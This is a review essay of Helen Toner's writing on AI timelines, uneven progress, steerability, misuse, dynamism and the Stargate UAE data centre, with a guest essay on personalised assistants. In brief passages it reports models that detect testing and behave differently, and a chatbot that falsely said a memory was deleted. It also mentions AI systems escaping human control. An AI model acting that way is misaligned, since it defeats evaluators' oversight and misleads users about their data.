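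By 2025 forecasts ranged from about three years to about twenty, and the longer ones came from well-known sceptics. Toner concludes that preparation should start now even if the sceptics are right, because it could take decades. She wants better ways to measure and understand AI systems, independent checks on AI companies, and more technical expertise in government. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* endorses her essay and cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, as an example of someone whose timelines are long by today's standards. His median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

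One reader objected that the post was not very rigorous. He cited a survey in which 76 per cent of AI researchers doubted that current approaches would achieve AGI, and said the burden of proof was still on people who expect it soon. Another reader thought timelines had shortened only among people Toner knows in tech circles, and described a room of computational physicists who laughed when someone asked if AI would soon replace them.

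These are good objections to any claim that experts in general agree, but they weaken Toner's conclusion less. The survey figure is about methods, not dates, and a researcher can doubt today's methods while expecting better ones within twenty years. Her conclusion also doesn't depend on a majority of experts agreeing. If preparing takes decades, a substantial chance of advanced AI by the 2040s is reason enough to begin.

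In "2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026", Toner asked how good AI might get at tasks beyond mathematics and coding. She explained why this is uncertain in her October 2025 talk on jaggedness. Developers had learned to improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, but the method needs a reliable way to tell which answers are good. A program can be tested by running it, whereas nobody can score a business strategy until years later. If the skills that models gain from checkable problems carry over to other tasks, progress in mathematics is an early sign of progress everywhere. If they don't, AI could become excellent at proofs but remain mediocre at tasks such as planning an event.

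In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin still counted the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. He was also careful about extrapolating from the models of 2024 and 2025, because much of their improvement came from letting them think for longer before answering. Going from no thinking time to one minute was practical, but the world doesn't have enough chips to give models a hundred minutes for ordinary questions, so some of that gain may not be repeatable.

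### Three debates about where the technology is going

In her most popular post, "Unresolved debates about the future of AI", Toner recalled two contradictory pieces of news from a single day in late 2024. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was struggling to scale up its models, and OpenAI announced o3, which a famously sceptical researcher called a significant breakthrough. Toner thought there was some truth in both, and she split the argument into three debates about the technology.

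One recurring subject is how far the current AI paradigm can go. Toner finds "is scale all you need?" a misguided question, because developers have never just made the same model bigger. They have also kept adding things such as reasoning and the ability to act as agents. She prefers to ask whether developers are on a good branch of the "tech tree" or will have to backtrack. In favour of the current branch, a decade of small and medium-sized improvements has added up to a great deal, and researchers at the companies think they have several new things to scale. Against it, models still made things up, rarely said "I don't know" when they should have, and had no good way of learning gradually on the job, as a person does over six months.

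Her best illustration is a chart by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR timed people on a set of tasks, then used those times to measure how long a task each AI system could complete. That length had been doubling every seven months, and if the trend continued, AI systems would complete month-long tasks by about 2030. But METR counted a system as able to do a task if it succeeded half the time, and the tasks were self-contained problems in software and reasoning. The chart is therefore much less informative for someone who needs 99 per cent reliability in a messy office.

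Toner later took up the debate about AI improving AI at CSET. The philosopher Toby Ord has since made the sceptical case in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. He expects a gradual feedback loop involving thousands of researchers and AI systems, unlike the older picture of one program rewriting its own code until it is superintelligent. He argues that coding may not be what holds research back, because someone also has to choose the experiments and invent new designs. Even if an AI could do all of this, progress might level off as the need for computing power grows.

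The remaining debate is whether AI will continue to be a tool. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton, think it can and should remain one, under human control. Toner calls this a very reasonable starting point and says it was true of nearly all AI systems at the time. If it stays true, the important question is who uses AI and for what, and there is little need to worry about the system's own goals.

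She gives three reasons for doubt. AI systems are "grown, not built". An algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the result seems to work, whereas engineers assemble a smartphone from parts they understand. Some models had also begun to detect when they were being tested and to behave differently, which defeats the purpose of a test. And companies can make a lot of money from systems that carry out long, complicated tasks with little supervision. The commercial reason seems the strongest, because it doesn't depend on odd behaviour in today's models. It is also the one governments could do most about, and Toner allows that people might decide not to build such systems.

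### Jaggedness

The ninth post, "Taking Jaggedness Seriously", is Toner's longest treatment of the shape of AI progress. Her examples pair an impressive result with a baffling failure. The best models of 2024 got about half the answers right on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, but struggled to say whether two lines crossed once or twice. Google's Gemini sold merchandise online in an experiment called AI Village, then wrote a blog post about technical bugs, nearly all of which were its own failures to click in the right place. Claude, running a small shop in Anthropic's office, passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, and it sold metal cubes at a loss.

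Many people expect the gaps to close. Toner's main example is a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, which labels GPT-2 a preschooler and GPT-4 a smart high-schooler, and continues in a straight line to an automated AI researcher. She gave four reasons why AI might stay uneven instead:

- Some results are much easier to check than others, which matters for reinforcement learning.
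- Some work comes with its context already written down. A programmer can paste a codebase into a model. A colleague of Toner's who manages CSET's finances has to know which of Georgetown's guidance documents are out of date and whom to call for an exception.
- Some users have adversaries. Nobody is trying to trick a scientist's research assistant, but a military system faces an enemy with every reason to do so.
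- Some work is physical, or partly physical. A robot can mix and test certain new materials by itself, but an event planner may need to walk through the venue.

If she is right, there may never be a moment when companies "drop in" AI workers to replace human ones. AI would probably have transformed much of the economy before such a worker existed, and organisations that can change how they work, especially new ones, would gain an advantage. Combinations of people and AI would matter for longer, so designers should think harder about how the two work together. Toner also wants more arguments between people who follow AI closely and "grizzled" veterans of practical work, because each group knows important things the other tends to miss.

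Her examples are now old, but similar experiments continue. By 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, the agents in AI Village were organising live events, and AI managers at a real cafe and shop were dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. These jobs were more ambitious than selling merchandise online, though models still struggled with complex real-world tasks.

This is compatible with Toner's talk, in which she said the curve was probably rising for many of the hard tasks too. Her claim about the order in which abilities arrive is harder to test than a claim that AI will never do something.

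### Steerability

Toner's second post is about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. She argues that the core challenge is "steerability", meaning whether anyone can reliably direct an advanced AI system at all. People who discuss alignment often begin with whose values a system should follow. The post is subtitled "'Steered to where' is a different question from 'steerable at all'".

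Passengers on a ship with a broken rudder may disagree about the destination, but settling that argument won't repair the rudder. Similarly, people with opposite politics can want the same technical research. The remark that AI is "grown, not built" also applies here, because developers who don't understand a system part by part can only test its behaviour and hope it holds in new situations.

Other researchers use "steerability" more narrowly. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) defines it as whether a model reliably satisfies a wide range of specific user goals, and measures this by having models rewrite texts. Even strong models made unrequested changes. Better prompts and extra training helped to varying degrees, but these changes remained a problem. The experiment shows that following instructions precisely is difficult even when the stakes are low and the request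 is clear, though spoiling a paragraph's tone while simplifying it is very different from escaping human direction.

The obvious objection is that steerability solves only half of the problem and could make the other half worse, since a perfectly steerable system would also obey a dictator. Toner lists people using AI to take and keep power among the threats in a later post, so she clearly thinks it matters what AI is steered toward. Calling steerability the core of the problem makes sense if it means the hardest technical part, but ranking it as the greatest danger would need a further argument.

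### Adaptation buffers

Toner's third post is about people who want to do harm with AI. She begins with an argument she often hears in AI safety circles. AI is getting better at coding and science, which could make it much easier to attack infrastructure or release a new bioweapon. Some terrorist group will try, society can't reliably stop such attacks, and one success could kill thousands or even millions of people. Its proponents conclude that the only answer is nonproliferation, which means keeping the most capable models out of most people's hands indefinitely.

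In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts everything except the conclusion. She objects because, as she also told Labenz, each ability soon gets cheaper even as the best models get more expensive. A government can watch the most advanced projects by looking for enormous computing clusters, but to stop anyone from using AI to make smallpox, it has to restrict one fixed ability that will soon need far less equipment. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Eventually inspectors would have to watch everyone with a large garden, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

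In 2023, only a few companies could afford to build the best models, and they could control who used them. By 2025, according to FAR.AI's *AI in 2025*, freely downloadable models such as QwQ-32B soundly beat the best models of a year or two earlier. QwQ-32B has 32 billion parameters, few enough for a compressed version to run on a high-end gaming graphics card. Its developers cannot take it back from people who have downloaded it.

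Toner calls the time between those two points an adaptation buffer. The leading models show what criminals will soon be able to do, and society can use the delay to prepare. For biological attacks, she thought the buffer had already begun by April 2025, because OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. If that ability also spreads in one to two years, most of the buffer will be gone by the end of 2026. Toner doesn't give this date herself, and biological capabilities could take longer to spread than general ones.

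Toner suggests using the time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, develop broad-spectrum antivirals and help power and water companies improve their cybersecurity. She calls these ideas a sketch rather than proper recommendations, because she is not an expert in biosecurity or cybersecurity. She supports delaying the open release of dangerous abilities for a while, but disputes the idea that restrictions can work forever.

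*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged more attention to adaptation as a complement to measures that change what AI systems can do. Toner's main contribution is to tie adaptation to the limited period before a particular ability spreads. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* makes a similar comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and they were enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

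The best objection came from a reader who feared that attackers have too large an advantage. Security experts have shown how easily someone could drive up to a water treatment plant at night and reach the reservoir unnoticed, so a year or two of warning may change little. Another commenter suggested that if such attacks are already easy and almost never happen, perhaps few people want to carry them out. Neither comment settles the matter, because AI could change how many people can attack even if it doesn't change how many want to.

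Toner concedes that much of the worry is justified. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil, "I don't particularly like our chances," she writes. She is even less hopeful that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. She suspects that many supporters of nonproliferation are really worried about losing control of AI, and talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable.

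### A dynamist vision

Toner returned to nonproliferation in May 2025, this time as an example of a wider habit. In an essay also published in the magazine AI Frontiers as *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, she borrows a distinction from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*. Postrel contrasts dynamism, "a world of constant creation, discovery, and competition", with stasis, a regulated world that values stability and control.

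Critics often accuse people in AI safety of hating technology or fearing all risk. Toner says neither is true of the people she knows in the field, who are enthusiastic early adopters, many of whom like a bet with a small chance of an enormous payoff. She thinks the critics are really reacting to stasis. Her examples include the assumption that fewer leading AI projects would be safer, a push in 2023 to license the training of advanced models, and a paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers worldwide real-time surveillance as a defence against civilisation-ending inventions. She had helped run two workshops on licensing, which concluded that it was not feasible, at least at that time.

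Toner expects people in AI safety to reply that dynamism is useless if all humans are dead. She agrees, so she includes human agency in her definition of dynamism. Under that definition, an economy in which AI systems invent and compete while people have no say would not be dynamic, and neither would a world that prevented catastrophe by giving all power to one government or company.

She admits she has no real solutions, but several existing proposals fit Postrel's rules for a dynamic society. Transparency requirements and protection for whistleblowers let people act on better information and criticise the powerful. Outside auditors make companies' promises more credible. Openly available models let many people experiment, though she wants some precautions before developers release the most advanced ones.

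One long reply accepted the distinction but argued that dynamism depends on stable rules. People need time to make agreements, see how they work and correct them, and AI may change the situation too fast for that. Toner's essay does not answer this objection. Transparency and audits also work slowly, so they might help least in the fast scenarios that worry her most.

### Supercomputers in the Emirates

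In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a project to build a large AI data centre in Abu Dhabi. Toner responded with her most combative post, "Building supercomputers for autocrats probably isn't good for democracy, actually".

The companies had a political and a commercial case for the project. According to MEA Tech Watch's *OpenAI’s “Stargate UAE” Sparks Debate Over AI, Democracy, and Authoritarianism*, OpenAI presented it as a way to counter China's push for "autocratic AI" with a network built on democratic values. The one-gigawatt centre would serve the Emirates and customers within 2,000 miles. According to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, the commercial attractions are plentiful energy, fast construction and good connections to growing markets. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculated that a company should be willing to pay at least double American power prices to open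 a data centre one year sooner, and ranked the United States and the Emirates as the most competitive places to build. It also warned that a war in the Middle East could push the Emirates down to fourth.

Toner explained her view in more detail in a later interview with 80,000 Hours. The Emirates is an autocracy that bans political parties, holds mass trials of dissidents and persecutes their families, and it was reportedly going to receive hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips. Companies say that China would make the same deal if America refused, but Toner and Wiblin answered that China could not make the chips and so had no comparable offer.

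Some in Washington had worried about security as well. FAI's *Notes from the UAE* says that G42, an Emirati AI company, used to hold stakes in Chinese firms and allegedly gave Huawei technology that helped the Chinese military extend the range of its missiles. The American government had nevertheless embraced the partnership by May 2025.

The commercial case is strong, but it doesn't support the claim about democracy, because a country can be an excellent place to build a data centre and still be a bad place to put that much power. Some readers thought it unfair to single out OpenAI, since Cisco and Oracle had sold technology to authoritarian governments for decades. Others replied that OpenAI had invited the criticism by describing a business deal as a service to democracy. That seems right, and it fits the post's subtitle, about the "spin" around the project.

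### Personalised AI

Bogen's guest essay, *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, is about companies' power over their own users. She had studied targeted advertising and social media for nearly a decade, and AI companies' plans for assistants that "know you" looked familiar to her. She argues that language models are fairly interchangeable, so companies have a strong incentive to keep customers by remembering things about them. One assistant may then store details of someone's work emails, blood tests and family quarrels, and use any of them to sell products or hold the person's attention.

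Personalisation also makes safety testing harder. Testers usually examine a model on its own, but some risks appear only when it has months of information about one person. Users can't easily protect themselves either. Bogen's team found that a chatbot's replies sometimes stated that a memory had been deleted, but further questioning showed that it still had the information. A reader couldn't reproduce this with ChatGPT and asked for the transcript. The finding needs that kind of support, though her argument about incentives doesn't depend on it.

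In *AI Companion Piece*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that personalisation would by default go much as it did with social media, perhaps more so. He called it "a very real concern" but far from his biggest. FOSI's *The AI Personalization Safety Debate* (2026) discusses a case for personalisation, in which systems would use what they know about people to help them, even if those people then used the product less. FOSI adds that this works only if companies accept slower growth, which is close to Bogen's point.

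### How Toner argues

Toner usually separates two questions that people treat as one. She distinguishes whether anyone can steer an AI system from where it should go, and the cost of the best model from the cost of last year's abilities. She also tends to reject both the most dismissive answer and the most alarmed one. For instance, she faults open-source advocates for stopping once they have shown that nonproliferation would fail, because the danger is still there. The jaggedness talk opens with the claim that "two things are true": AI models keep getting better, and they keep failing in confusing ways.

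The method is good at showing why intelligent people disagree, but it often leaves her without a recommendation, as in the dynamist essay. She doesn't always use it; on Stargate UAE, she takes a side.

None of the titles in the archive is about the OpenAI board crisis. Toner brings it up in a footnote to the dynamist essay, addressed to anyone "raging at me" because they believe she fired Altman as part of a plot by people obsessed with safety. She tells them they haven't been keeping up, repeats that Altman was not consistently candid, and refers them to a podcast and a book excerpt for the details.
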